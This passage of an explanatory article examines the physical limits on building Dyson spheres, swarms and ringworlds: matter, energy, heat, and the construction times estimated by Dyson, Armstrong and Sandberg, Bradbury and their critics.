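# Physical limits on building Dyson spheres and ringworlds: matter, energy, heat and construction time

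## What has been proposed, and what counts as a physical limit

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure, or a cloud of separate structures, that surrounds a star and captures much of its light. A ringworld is a solid ring around a star with living space on its inner surface. Both ideas have long appeared in science fiction and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and more recently in arguments about advanced AI. Some forecasters expect automated industry to surround the Sun with collectors within years or decades, and critics reply that physical limits make this impossible or very slow. Much of that disagreement depends on a few quantities and on what people mean by "physically impossible".

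### Dyson's argument of 1960

The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined stars surrounded by rings of artificial worlds in *Star Maker* (1937). The physicist Freeman Dyson put numbers to the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a short report in *Science* meant to tell astronomers where to look for alien civilisations. He reasoned that any civilisation we detect has probably had industry for millions of years, so it will have grown until it ran short of matter or energy. To estimate that limit, he used our solar system as a model, with Jupiter as the supply of matter and the Sun's whole output as the supply of energy.

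Dyson first estimated how long the expansion would take. At 1% growth a year, population and industry double about every seventy years, so they multiply by a trillion, or about forty doublings, in roughly 3,000 years. Dyson offered no argument for the 1%, and the 3,000 years depends entirely on that assumption, not on any limit set by matter or sunlight. An industry that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in forty years.

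Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer 2 to 3 metres thick depending on its density. Dyson thought this was enough for comfortable living space and all the machinery needed to use the sunlight. He did not ask how much of Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen and helium, could be used as building material. Taking the planet apart and rearranging it would take about 10³⁷ joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.

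From these figures Dyson concluded that an intelligent species should be expected to enclose its star within a few thousand years of becoming industrial, though he added that he was not predicting this for our own system. He and later astronomers therefore had a target to search for: dark objects at 200 to 300 kelvin (roughly −70 to +30 °C) that glow in the infrared. Astronomers have since made such searches. *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) examined about 11,000 spectra from a 1983 infrared satellite whose range included a million Sun-like stars, and found very few candidates, all of them ambiguous. This is weak evidence about feasibility, since civilisations may be rare.

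Dyson's terms "spherical shell" and "artificial biosphere" caused lasting confusion because readers pictured a solid ball. When readers objected in letters to *Science*, he answered within weeks that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible" (quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dyson Sphere*). He meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit. In an interview recorded in 1998 (Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*), he blamed the word "biosphere", by which he had meant only an inhabited region, and said he did not altogether approve of the name that science fiction had given his idea.

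### Four structures under one name

In a review of the literature, the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) uses "Dyson sphere" for any collection of artificial material around a star, whatever its shape, if the material gives off a lot of heat. This definition suits astronomers but is too broad for engineers, because the designs stay up for different reasons and so fail for different reasons.

| Structure | Form | What keeps it from falling into the star | Origin |
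|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson shell | A single rigid sphere enclosing the star | The stiffness of its own material | A misreading of Dyson's 1960 report |
| Dyson swarm | A large number of separate collectors or habitats | The orbital motion of each one | Dyson's own idea |
| Dyson bubble | A cloud of very light reflectors that hover in place | The pressure of starlight | Proposals for hovering solar sails |
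| Ringworld | A solid ring with artificial gravity on its inner surface | Its spin, with the ring's strength holding it together | Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld* (1970) |

A swarm differs from a shell in how it can grow as well as in how it stays up. Anders Sandberg, in *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, points out that half a shell is unstable, so its builders would have to lock the pieces together all at once. A swarm can start with one collector and never be completed. A full swarm captures most of the Sun's output and a partial swarm only a small fraction, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

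Niven's ring has about the diameter of Earth's orbit and is 1.6 million kilometres wide, so its surface area is about three million times Earth's. It has to spin at about 1,200 kilometres per second, forty times Earth's orbital speed, to produce nearly Earth-normal gravity. At that speed every part of the ring would fly off into space if the rest did not hold it, so Niven had to invent a material strong enough to do this.

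### Sunlight, mass, gravity and heat

Solar luminosity, the Sun's total power output, is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) puts human energy use in 2019 at 18.5 trillion watts, so the Sun emits about twenty trillion times as much power as people use. Sunlight at Earth's distance carries 1,369 watts per square metre. Perfect collectors there would need an area of 13.5 billion square metres, a square 116 kilometres on a side, to match all human consumption. Capturing all of the Sun's output at that distance would take about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, or 550 million times the surface of the Earth.

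How much matter such an area needs depends on areal density, the mass per square metre of collecting surface. Dyson's layer had two tonnes per square metre. A Dyson bubble has to make do with about a gram, for a reason that takes a little physics. Light pushes on whatever it strikes, and the push weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, exactly as gravity does. If the two forces balance at one distance, they balance at every distance, and only the areal density decides whether they do. For a surface that absorbs all the light, the critical value is

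L / (4πGMc),

where L is the solar luminosity, G the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and c the speed of light. The result is about 0.8 grams per square metre, which Wright compares to the thinnest gold leaf.

Light pushes a mirror twice as hard as an absorber, because it bounces back. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, accordingly gives 1.53 grams per square metre for a perfect reflector. (Sandberg gives the lower figure for a perfect mirror, apparently by mistake, since his formula is for an absorber.) Real energy collectors would absorb some light and reflect the rest, so their values would fall between the two. At the lower density, a complete bubble at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of only about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, close to that of the large asteroid Pallas. Sunlight would blow away any collector with less mass per square metre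 than the critical value, so this value also limits how thin an orbiting collector can be.

Matter for anything heavier than a bubble probably has to come from a planet, and a planet's own gravity holds it together. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull all its matter apart against that gravity. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R it is

3GM² / (5R).

Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the minimum energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity, is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun radiates that much in under 80 minutes, while humanity would take about three billion years to consume it at the 2019 rate. The feasibility of dismantling Mercury therefore depends on how much power is available, and a builder who is just starting would not have the Sun's full output.

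For Jupiter, the same formula gives about 2 × 10³⁶ joules, or some 170 years of the Sun's output, which is about a fifth of Dyson's 800 years. The true value is somewhat higher because Jupiter is denser towards its centre, and Dyson also meant to include the energy needed to rearrange the material. But he showed no working, and his figure is best read as a generous round number.

Energy that a builder collects does not go away once it has done its work. Nearly all of it ends as waste heat, which machinery has to radiate into space if it is not to overheat. Storage only delays this. Wright notes that over long periods the energy anyone could store is negligible beside what the star puts out, although a civilisation could send some of it away as laser light or radio waves. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a surface can shed heat:

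P = σAT⁴.

Here P is the power radiated, A the area, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The formula is for an ideal black surface, and real surfaces radiate less. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, each square metre radiates about 460 watts, a third of the sunlight a square metre receives at Earth's distance from the Sun.

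A full swarm or shell at that distance would therefore settle at around 394 kelvin (121 °C) if it absorbed all the sunlight and radiated from its outside. At Dyson's distance, twice as far out, the area is four times as large and the temperature drops to about 278 kelvin, just above the freezing point of water. That falls within the range he gave astronomers.

### Three kinds of limit

People who say a Dyson sphere is impossible may mean that a law of nature forbids it, that a particular design would fail, or that nobody knows how to build it. These claims need different evidence and lead to different conclusions.

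Some physical laws apply to every builder. Energy has to come from somewhere, lifting a tonne of rock against gravity takes the same energy whoever does it, and heat has to leave through a surface. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical intelligences that would run on machinery around stars or black holes, says that thermodynamics constrains computing however advanced the builders are. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) treats two physical limits as ceilings on growth: the point at which energy demand equals the Sun's luminosity, and the speed of light, which caps how fast a civilisation can spread once it has used up its own star.

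Short of those ceilings, laws of this sort usually set requirements for a project and rarely forbid it outright. For a swarm whose machinery can run at 1,000 kelvin, Sandberg's formula for the smallest sphere that can cool itself by radiation gives a radius of about 24 million kilometres, less than a sixth of Earth's distance from the Sun. That sphere has about a fortieth of the area of one at Earth's distance. A cooler swarm must be larger, whatever the technology, if it uses the Sun's full output and turns all of it to heat. Given the builder's available power, requirements like this also set minimum construction times.

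Other limits apply to only one design. A limit counts as a design limit, however severe it is, if another design with the same purpose avoids it. The rigid shell is the clearest case. Wright finds that no material made of atoms comes near the stiffness it would need, because even the strongest chemical bonds are far too weak. That finding rests on physics as solid as the Stefan–Boltzmann law, but it is still a design limit because a swarm in orbit needs no such stiffness.

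Stability can differ even between versions of one design. McInnes shows that a uniform mirror large enough to act as a "stellar engine", hovering above a star and slowly towing it, is always unstable, so a small displacement from its balance point grows. If most of the mass is in a ring around the edge, the mirror can return to its balance point without steering, provided it hovers far enough from the star. Similarly, a bubble, which is a static cloud of reflectors, is generally unstable, but a dense enough one can in principle stabilise itself.

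*Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that an unsteered full swarm on randomised orbits would destroy itself almost at once through collisions. A builder who arranges the orbits and controls the collectors faces a different problem, which may or may not be easier.

Other obstacles are gaps in present technology. Smith rejects Venus as a construction site because its surface is at 738 kelvin and its air pressure is 92 times Earth's. Existing machines fail in these conditions, but no physical law prevents a machine from working there. Thin reflectors are a similar case. McInnes cites a 1979 result that an aluminium film stays reflective at a thickness of 15 nanometres. Such a film has a mass of about 0.04 grams per square metre, which is well within a bubble's allowance and leaves most of that allowance for supports and equipment. However, we cannot yet make enough of it to surround a star.

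Exploratory engineering is the study of designs that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. It deliberately sets technology gaps aside, so it can show that a design is possible but not when it could be built. A technology gap can be good evidence that nobody will build a swarm by 2050, because closing it takes time, but it is poor evidence that nobody ever will.

Doubling time, the time in which a self-replicating industry doubles its capacity, is both a physical and a technological constraint. Dyson's figure of 3,000 years depended on it. A factory that copies itself has to spend energy on each copy and get rid of the heat, so for any given design and power supply, physics sets a minimum doubling time. How close real machines could come to that minimum depends on technology, and there is very little experience to go by.

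## The case that a swarm could be built within decades

The best-known argument for fast construction comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if intelligent life is at all likely to arise. They argued that a civilisation with the output of one star could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within its reach. If each probe carried 30 grams, the launches would use at most the energy the Sun puts out in six hours. They needed a Dyson swarm to supply that energy, so they worked out how humans could build one from the planet Mercury. They estimated that taking the planet apart would take 31 years and 85 days.

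Armstrong and Sandberg did not need a precise construction time for their paper's purpose, because thirty years and three thousand years are both negligible beside the age of the galaxy. Their 31 years also begin only once a fully automated mining operation is running on Mercury, and they expected humans to have self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence "over the next few millennia". Forecasters who apply the figure to this century have to argue separately for the starting date.

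The calculation is in the fourth section of a preprint dated March 2013. In an online discussion, a reader who compared the preprint with the version in *Acta Astronautica* reported that the journal version cuts this eight-page section, including the part on Mercury, to one paragraph. If so, the best-known estimate of how long a swarm would take to build does not appear in the published article.

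### The method and its two premises

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, a term they take from Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular nanotechnology. They also want designs that humans could plausibly achieve one day. They concede that plausibility is much harder to show than physical possibility, and they adopt two premises to distinguish them.

One premise is that people can eventually learn to do anything that nature does. Living things copy themselves, so machines should be able to as well. *E. coli*, with a mass of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, copies itself in many environments. A one-gram acorn can be described as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. The self-copying machines don't have to be robots in the usual sense, since reprogrammed cells would also count.

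The other premise is that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new machines and factories. If so, the size of a project is no obstacle in itself, because a builder with enough time, energy and equipment that makes more equipment can eventually take a planet apart.

In a blog post collected under *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg estimates how long construction would take without self-replication. A present-day solar cell factory might produce two million square metres a year. At that rate, it would need about 140 million billion years to cover a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, and a million such factories would still need 140 billion years. Most people who find a Dyson swarm absurd are probably picturing this kind of construction. Factories that build more factories would take far less time, because the time then depends on the logarithm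 of the area.

Biology is excellent evidence that the laws of physics allow self-replication, but weaker evidence that machines could replicate on rock and sunlight in a vacuum while also making products such as mirrors and launchers. Bacteria and oaks get water, air and useful chemicals from their surroundings, and Armstrong and Sandberg admit that a replicator on an asteroid would have a harder time extracting materials. The most detailed machine design they cite is a probe that the engineer Robert Freitas described in 1980. Its replicator would have a mass of 500 tons and would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. They treat 500 tons as an upper bound because Freitas made very cautious assumptions. They also cite a NASA design from the same year for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, but nobody has built either machine.

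The argument depends more on the automation premise, which is about physical work. Besides software that can design a smelter, it requires machines that can dig the ore, run the smelter, repair it and build the next one without help.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives two successes in response to the complaint that this sort of reasoning never works. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and concluded that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel but gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide relay of three satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point and that a full list of attempts might show a much worse record.

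Tsiolkovsky's equation showed which fuels could work, but he could not have used it to predict the 41-year wait. Epoch AI considers the Mercury plan a striking example of the method, and wants researchers to repeat such studies with explicit assumptions about the number and abilities of AI workers. It knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's model of a robot-built solar industry that doubles in weeks.

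### What they would build, and from what

The collectors in the plan are simple. Large, light mirrors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and focus sunlight onto heat engines, and perhaps some solar cells, which turn it into useful power. The swarm can then beam the power wherever it is needed. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that collectors could collide or shade one another, but regard both as minor problems because orbit designs already exist and the swarm would have plenty of energy for course corrections.

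A sphere at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms and is about 70% metal and 30% silicate. If half of that mass becomes reflectors, there are 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of the sphere. As solid iron, that would be a sheet half a millimetre thick, which they call ample. They expect a real mirror to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts.

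The 3.92 kilograms is what half of Mercury provides when spread over the whole sphere, not a calculated requirement for a mirror. Rational Animations' *Let's take over the universe in three easy steps*, the script of a popular video about the paper, explains that Mercury is the conservative choice because the plan doesn't rely on future materials that would allow much thinner collectors. A builder with such materials could leave most of the planet intact.

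### The five assumptions

No early builder could supply Mercury's binding energy, and the plan gets around this with a feedback loop. Machines on Mercury launch rock into space, factories there turn it into collectors, the collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the machines launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions about the loop:

1. Collectors deliver one third of the sunlight they catch as usable power at Mercury, after all losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
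2. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. One tenth of the delivered energy goes into launching material, for example with mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers). The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing, or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn launched material into collectors and put them in the right orbits.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

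Most of these assumptions look cautious. It takes about nine megajoules to bring a kilogram from Mercury's surface to escape velocity, so the third assumption allows another 81 megajoules for processing it. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy of chemical bonds below one megajoule per mole. A kilogram of iron contains about 18 moles, so breaking every bond in it would use less than a quarter of the 81 megajoules. In a later post, Sandberg puts the energy needed to heat and melt a kilogram of silicon at only 2.65 megajoules.

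The square kilometre of panels is a modest start, but panels on the ground are in darkness half the time and catch slanting light for much of the rest, which probably delays the project by about a year. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that the five-year period is much longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun.

They also list complications that their estimate leaves out. Mercury's outer layers contain less iron than its core, so more of the early material would be waste. Late in the project the orbits would be crowded, and the exposed core would need cooling, although its heat might be useful. Lifting material would get easier, however, as the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens.

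Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a major government could plausibly set up a small mine on Mercury today and launch material to an orbiting factory that makes collectors. It would be very expensive and nobody is likely to try, but they see no fundamental technological barrier. They see their plan as a fully automated version of that mine. This is perhaps the most persuasive point in the optimists' case, because every step resembles something engineers already know how to do. The new element is that the mine and the factory would also produce more mines and factories.

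### The growth loop in numbers

The preprint gives the inputs and two graphs but no equations for the loop, though the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Sunlight at Mercury's average distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, nearly seven times as much as at Earth. A square kilometre of collectors receives 9.1 billion watts and delivers about 3 billion, of which 300 million go into lifting material. Lifting each kilogram takes nine megajoules, so this is enough to lift about 34 kilograms a second, or 2,900 tonnes a day.

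Over five years, one square kilometre of collectors yields 5.3 million tonnes of material. Half of it is usable, which is enough to make about 680 square kilometres of new collectors at 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

A collector's energy payback time, meaning the time it needs to produce the energy spent on building it, is 2.7 days. Each square metre of collector requires 7.84 kilograms of lifted rock, because half of the rock is waste. Lifting and processing take 90 megajoules per kilogram, or about 700 megajoules in total, which the finished square metre produces in 2.7 days at 3,000 watts. The collector keeps working for years after that, but processing and placement take five years before it can start.

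The five years is therefore a delay, not a doubling time, though forum discussions of the paper have often confused the two. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so with a doubling time of five years the project would take about 276 years. Armstrong and Sandberg get 31 years because the swarm grows several-hundredfold in the time that one batch of rock takes to become collectors.

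The exact total depends on how one models the delay. The simplest model assumes that everything launched during a five-year period starts work together at the end of it. The collector area then grows from 1 square kilometre to about 680 after five years, 460,000 after ten, 310 million after fifteen, 210 billion after twenty and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ after twenty-five. A full swarm needs 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. The collectors working in year 25 can lift the rest of the planet in about two more years, finishing Mercury around year 27, and the last batch starts work in year 30.

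Batches flatter the plan a little, because rock launched on the last day of a period becomes a collector at once. A stricter version makes every kilogram wait the full five years:

dA/dt = A(t − D) / p.

Here A is the collector area at time t, D is the delay of five years, and p is the payback time of 2.7 days. The equation expresses the fact that the collectors that start work today come from rock launched five years ago, with the power available then. After a jerky start the growth becomes exponential, at a rate g that satisfies

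g = e^(−gD) / p.

With these inputs, the growth rate g is about 0.985 per year, so the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. The last rock leaves Mercury after about 36 years, and the last collector starts operating after about 41.

The published figure of 31 years and 85 days lies between the two versions. Gravity may explain part of the remaining difference. Lifting a kilogram from the surface of the intact planet takes nine megajoules, but the average over the whole dismantling is about 5.5. Using that average throughout the strict version gives a little over 32 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also report that most of the mass leaves in the last four years, and in the strict version about 98% does. Their arithmetic is therefore sound on their assumptions, and "30 to 40 years" fairly states the result.

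### Which assumptions matter

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details are not very important as long as the feedback loop works. Changing one input at a time in the strict version can test this claim.

| Change to the inputs | Time until all of Mercury has been launched |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| Half as much useful power from each collector | 41 years |
| A tenth as much useful power from each collector | 59 years |
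| A starting array of 1 square metre | 50 years |
| A delay of 10 years | 63 years |
| A delay of 2.5 years | 20 years |
| A delay of 1 year | 10 years |
| No delay | About 100 days |

They are right about energy, and even understate their case. They write that the time for dismantling scales linearly with the available energy, but in a loop with a fixed delay the effect is much weaker. Losing nine tenths of the power less than doubles the time. The size of the starting array also matters little. Starting with a panel the size of a table instead of a square kilometre adds 14 years to the project.

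The total time, however, is nearly proportional to the delay, so the result of "decades" mostly reflects the choice of five years, the input with the least argument behind it. Sandberg later attributed the length of the estimate to slow transport. He estimated that moving material across a distance like that between Earth and the Sun naturally takes about a year, so five years is generous for transport. But the delay also has to cover turning raw rock into working collectors, and orbital periods give no guide to how long that takes.

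The loop also includes only collectors. Launchers, smelters and workshops have to multiply as fast as the power supply, or the extra power can't be used. The plan's mass and energy budgets leave room for this equipment, since half the planet is available for heat engines or can go unused, and 81 megajoules per kilogram is a lot for processing. But the plan has no separate allowance for the time needed to build it. In the strict version, launching peaks at about 10¹⁶ kilograms a second, which is more than 100 kilograms a second from each square metre of Mercury's original surface. No physical law forbids this rate, but it is far greater than the output of the small government mine that made the plan sound familiar.

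Because of the delay, less than 1% of the swarm is working when the last rock leaves Mercury. The rest is still being processed or travelling to its orbit. The power beamed to the planet therefore peaks at around 9 × 10²³ watts, a quarter of one percent of the Sun's output. This is far less than critics assume when they picture most of the Sun's light trained on Mercury, but it would still overheat the machinery on the surface unless the builder found a way to remove the heat.

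*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay mostly about the heat problem, describes another way to speed the project up, which is to grow as far as possible on Mercury's surface before launching anything. Mercury presents a disc of about 19 million square kilometres to the Sun. Growing from one square kilometre to that size takes 24 of the 55 doublings, all of which could happen on the ground. If the machines there could copy themselves quickly, this would cut a good part of the 30 to 40 years.

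Lighter collectors also help. If they had a tenth of the mass per square metre, a builder could launch enough material for a full swarm in about 24 years, and nine tenths of Mercury would remain.

Armstrong and Sandberg named the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the probes' rockets, rather than the swarm, as their paper's most vulnerable assumptions. This fits their purpose, because their argument about aliens would have worked equally well if the swarm took a thousand years to build. Ten times as much large-grained dust, however, would have stopped most of the probes.

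### Bradbury's eleven days

The idea of dismantling Mercury with its own growing power supply predates the 2013 paper. Armstrong and Sandberg say that an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury inspired theirs. Bradbury, who was interested in enormous computers that would use a star's whole output, described his analysis on a mailing list in July 1999.

His estimates were far more aggressive. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, quotes him as claiming that dismantling Mercury and harvesting the Sun's entire output would take about 11 days, with solar panels of one kilogram per square metre. He thought that, with that much power, dismantling everything else except Saturn and Jupiter would take about 12 years. Saturn would take about 60 years and Jupiter about 600, close to Dyson's estimate of 800.

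Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, found 11 days "awfully swift" and asked how machines could survive on a surface that was already so hot. Bradbury (1999) replied in *SPACE* with the basic strategy. A growing array of collectors beams power down to Mercury, and mass drivers all over the surface throw selected materials into space. Bradbury said that 11 days required the mass doubling times of nanotechnology. He thought speed was limited by how thin the collectors could be and how long it would take to move them to the far side of the Sun. A third limit might appear once the incoming power exceeded any possible cooling. He had a rough draft of a paper and a computer program that simulated the process.

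Two days later, Bradbury (1999) took up the cooling problem in *Planetary Dismantlement*. He proposed beaming the power as laser light of a single colour, which suitable cells might convert to electricity with 70 to 90% efficiency, so that less of it would become heat. The planet could absorb some of the remaining heat, the departing cargo could carry some away, and radiators on tall diamond-like stalks could shed the rest. He also noted that his energy budget was cautious, since it allowed for breaking every atomic bond in the planet. But he called his ranking of the heat sinks a gut feeling, and wrote that it was difficult to know where the bottlenecks were without real designs.

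Bradbury's estimate of 11 days and Armstrong and Sandberg's of 31 years differ mainly in how much time they allow for manufacturing and transport. Without the five-year delay, Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 inputs give about 100 days, and Bradbury's much lighter collectors would account for some of the remaining gap. Both calculations find that a builder would have enough energy to take Mercury apart in weeks or months.

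Sandberg makes the same point in his blog post with a model constrained only by energy. He assumes collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre and yield 300 watts each, built with material from Earth, which has much stronger gravity than Mercury. Lifting and melting a kilogram then takes about 40 megajoules, and each square metre collects that much energy in 37 hours. Growing from a few hundred square metres to a full swarm at Earth's distance takes about 50 times as long, or 78 days. He says his and Armstrong's estimate was much longer because of complications this model leaves out, including the heating of the planet and a year or so for transport. He gives that estimate as 40 years, but the preprint gives 31. The 40-year figure happens to match the time at which the last collector starts work in the strict version.

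### Sandberg's later design

In an online discussion of the paper, Sandberg wrote that he had come to prefer solar-thermal conversion, in which concentrated sunlight heats an engine, because it uses the whole spectrum while solar cells use only part of it. He remembered the 2013 plan as relying on solar cells and microwave beams, but the preprint already favours mirrors and heat engines.

The change in mass is much bigger. Sandberg now prefers very light foil, similar to that of a Dyson bubble, to the heavy collectors of the Mercury plan. In the blog post, he credits Drexler with pointing out that one kilogram per square metre was an arbitrary choice and that the bubble's critical value of about 0.78 grams is a more natural one. This reduces the energy needed per square metre by a factor of nearly 1,300. Whether foil that thin could work as a collector is a question about areal density, but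 if it could, Sandberg says he would need only the biggest asteroids, not Mercury.

This version of the optimists' case is stronger than the famous one because it needs less than a thousandth of the material and the mining can be spread over many cold bodies with weak gravity, which makes lifting and cooling easier. Bradbury preferred Mercury because sunlight is much stronger there than in the asteroid belt, but weaker sunlight matters less when the collectors weigh so little. Nobody appears to have published a construction schedule for this version comparable to the 31-year estimate.

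Sandberg has also said he thinks a detailed model of how raw material becomes finished parts is missing. He grants that supplying energy and removing waste heat are not trivial, and that they could slow a mining operation concentrated in one place. His main worry, though, is how to decide how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment, since every miner, smelter and launcher made today leaves less material and power for the others. The 2013 calculation includes only one kind of machine, the collector, and replaces all the rest with a single five-year delay.

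## The case that it would take far longer or cannot be done

People who doubt that anyone will build a Dyson sphere raise four objections, and often don't distinguish between them. One is that a solid shell or ring is impossible, which Dyson himself believed. Another, which the physicist Richard Carrigan holds, is that a swarm is possible but would take many centuries. The science writer Adam Becker doubts the future machines and endless growth that fast construction would need. The physicist Angela Collier asks why anybody would want a Dyson sphere.

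### The letters of 1960

The oldest objection came from a misreading of Dyson's report. Soon after it appeared, the magazine *Science News Letter* described his idea as a hollow ball, and several readers wrote to *Science* to object that such a ball could not work. Bradbury (1999), in *HISTORY*, a short account for a radio journalist, blamed the magazine and pointed out that Dyson had never used the word "sphere". Bradbury (2001), in *Re*, put more of the blame on Dyson, writing that the report was so loosely worded that people misread it "before the ink was even dry".

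In his reply, Dyson disowned the solid shell, accepting the readers' objection in full, and made two other points, which Wright summarises. The infrared glow he wanted astronomers to look for did not depend on how or why anyone had built the swarm. Finding such a glow would be an important discovery, but it would not prove that aliens existed. Accepting the objection did not weaken his proposal to search for the glow, and none of his points concerned how long construction would take.

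Physicists went on refuting the solid sphere for decades. Bradbury mentions several Russian papers whose authors had probably not seen Dyson's reply. In 1985 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis calculated that a rigid shell would fail under the star's gravity. Carrigan finds the calculation convincing, though it leaves out light pressure and rotation. Bradbury allows that a shell might hold in one case, if something constantly pushed it outwards, as light pushes a solar sail. He credits the idea to the science fiction writers Frederik Pohl and Jack Williamson, and calls it difficult but not impossible.

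Papagiannis accepted that a swarm of separate structures could orbit a star, but he claimed it would intercept only about 1% of the star's light. *Dyson shells are possible*, a mailing-list post that quotes him, complains that he gave no calculation. Bradbury guessed that Papagiannis was thinking of planetoids big enough to have useful gravity.

Planetoids would do far worse than 1%. Jupiter's whole mass would make about 26,000 rocky balls the size of the Moon, and at Earth's distance from the Sun they would block less than a millionth of the sunlight. The same mass in Dyson's layer, 2 to 3 metres thick, would block all of it. How much light a swarm can catch depends almost entirely on how thinly the builder spreads the material. Carrigan makes this point in reply to Papagiannis, suggesting that an advanced builder might use thin silicon chips, solar panels or carbon nanotubes.

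### Carrigan's thousand years

The most direct statement that a swarm would take very long to build is in an engineering appendix to Carrigan's report on his infrared search. He notes that a sphere made from Jupiter would have a mass of 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, ten billion trillion times that of the International Space Station. The Great Wall of China has a mass of around 10¹² kilograms and took 2,500 years to build.

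Dyson estimated that dismantling Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Carrigan says this creates a bootstrap problem, because power would be low at first and would rise only as the collecting surface grew. He concludes that construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years, but he does not calculate how much longer.

At the Great Wall's average construction rate of 400 million kilograms a year, a Jupiter-mass sphere would take five billion billion years. The comparison adds little, because anyone who estimates thousands of years, including Carrigan, already assumes that industry will grow enormously.

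The bootstrap problem is a better argument, and it is stronger than he made it. Suppose the builder makes every square metre to Dyson's design and pays a proportional share of the total energy for it. The finished sphere would need 800 years to collect the energy that went into it, so each square metre also has an energy payback time of 800 years. If the builder puts all the power back into construction, the time to reach the Sun's full output is

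t = p × ln(L / P₀),

where p is the payback time, L the solar luminosity and P₀ the power available at the start. With humanity's present power use as the start, the logarithm is about 31 and the answer is roughly 25,000 years. The lower estimate of Jupiter's binding energy, 170 years of sunlight, still gives about 5,000 years. These figures assume that no energy is wasted.

A builder could avoid this problem by making thin collectors first. Those in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan would need only 2.7 days, rather than 800 years, to gather as much energy as it took to make them. Once the collectors surrounded the Sun, they could supply enough power to take Jupiter apart in 170 to 800 years.

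Carrigan's conclusion is therefore reasonable for the thick, habitable layer that Dyson described, but it does not carry over to a swarm of light collectors. His own point against Papagiannis, that the collectors might be very thin, also undercuts his thousand years. He does say that a partial sphere would be more practical to build. (The heat that dismantling would release is a separate reason to expect a long construction time, and it applies to Mercury too.)

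Writers who say that a Dyson sphere would take "thousands of years" may be relying on either Carrigan or Dyson, who had different reasons. Someone who expects robots to double industry every year can reject Dyson's assumption of 1% growth, but must still account for Carrigan's energy requirement, which depends on the sphere's design rather than the economy's growth rate.

### Machines that nobody has built

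A short energy payback time helps only if the builder's machines can use the energy to make more machines. Doubters point out that nobody has ever built a factory that makes all its own parts from raw rock. Today's factories depend on thousands of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own.

Importing even a small share of the material from Earth would be impractical for the Mercury plan, which turns half the planet into collectors, about 1.6 × 10²³ kilograms. If machines there made 99% of that mass and the last 1%, perhaps electronics, came from Earth, the imports would outweigh all of Earth's oceans. Slow copying would also make the plan take far longer. If each doubling took 500 years, as copying does for Freitas's probe, the plan's 55 doublings would take 27,500 years.

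Optimists mostly concede the facts, and Armstrong and Sandberg allowed millennia for such machines to appear. Becker disagrees more fundamentally. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), a critique of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, he attacks the idea that superintelligent AI will supply whatever technology is missing. According to *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, a physicist's enthusiastic review of the book, he sees "little scientific basis" for a Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, or for the miracles that are supposed to come after it.

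One of Becker's main targets is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, according to a reader's review called *Awesome nonfiction on technology*, imagines tiny robots assembling Dyson spheres on their way out into the universe. Becker is right that nobody has demonstrated anything like this. But this is a gap in present technology, and the first self-copying factory could be ten years away or five hundred.

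### Growth over a dozen powers of ten

Becker also objects more generally to extending growth curves. He told *Ars Technica* that the only thing that is always true of exponential growth is "that it ends". Publishers Weekly reports that he accuses Kurzweil of a specious understanding of exponential progress. The physicist who reviewed the book adds that leaving Earth does not remove the problem, because the part of space we can reach is finite and contains finite energy.

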